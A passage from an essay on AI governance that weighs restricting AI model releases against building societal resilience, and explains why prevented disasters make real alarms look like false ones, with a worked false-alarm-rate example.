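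They also object to extraordinary interventions on principle. In passages quoted by Stephen Downes, they say such interventions tend to respond to anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal process of government. The first objection applies to every preventive trigger, but the third does not apply to an if-then rule that a legislature debates and passes. Their case is therefore stronger against emergency bans than against rules set in advance.

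Resilience reduces the loss used in the decision rule. In the earlier example, restricting a model was worthwhile only for losses above $5.7 billion. If backups and faster repairs reduce the expected damage of a cyberattack from $10 billion to $4 billion, releasing the model becomes the better choice. These defences also help against models that no government can restrict, which matters because open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months.

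The main practical objection to resilience is that it requires many more people to act. A government can regulate a few AI companies, but strengthening a country's defences involves every hospital, bank and water company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this. They blame government dysfunction for the lack of investment in resilience, and warn that without this investment governments may have to impose harsher and less effective restrictions later.

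Resilience takes time to build. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. If AI spreads quickly, organisations will have less time to adapt. Resilience also offers less protection against a harm that nobody knows how to repair, such as a highly lethal engineered disease.

Restrictions can provide time to build resilience, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Relying on resilience alone makes most sense if restrictions would leak almost immediately or the defences are already in place.

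### When nothing happens

The thermostat problem makes it hard to judge from past alarms how much caution is justified, because successful prevention leaves no disaster to count. Suppose the developers of a programming language used by many websites issue emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Word of the flaws leaks before every site has installed the fixes, so some sites limit access for a few days. No mass attack follows, although attackers break into decoy servers that a researcher has left vulnerable.

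In this imagined case, the limits on access may have prevented a wave of attacks, or the fixes alone may have been enough. Attackers may have found the flaws harder to exploit on ordinary websites, or may have broken in without anyone noticing. The attacks on the decoys would show that someone could exploit the flaws, but not how many ordinary sites had been in danger, because the researcher set up the decoys to be easy targets.

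Nobody can observe what would have happened without a restriction, so when no disaster follows, a real alarm is easy to mistake for a false one. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are real, and restrictions prevent the disaster in 90% of those cases. Restrictions avert 18 disasters and two happen, so 98 alarms end without a disaster. A critic who counts all 98 as false will put the false-alarm rate at 98%, when it is actually 80%. This overestimate grows as restrictions become more effective.

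The public notices when a website goes offline or a school closes, but nobody can identify the people whom an early restriction protected. The countries that closed in 2020 before they had any outbreak faced this problem. It gives officials a reason to prefer reactive triggers, because an official who acts late can at least point to the damage that made action necessary.

Comparisons can provide part of the missing evidence. In the imagined case, if websites that stayed open and installed the fixes late had no more break-ins than websites that limited access, the limits probably achieved little. There may be no such comparison when an alarm affects only one AI model. The company can still write down, before deciding whether to restrict the model, how likely it thinks the harm is and what evidence would change its mind. Outsiders can then check whether its estimates were reasonable across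 many alarms, including those it didn't act on.
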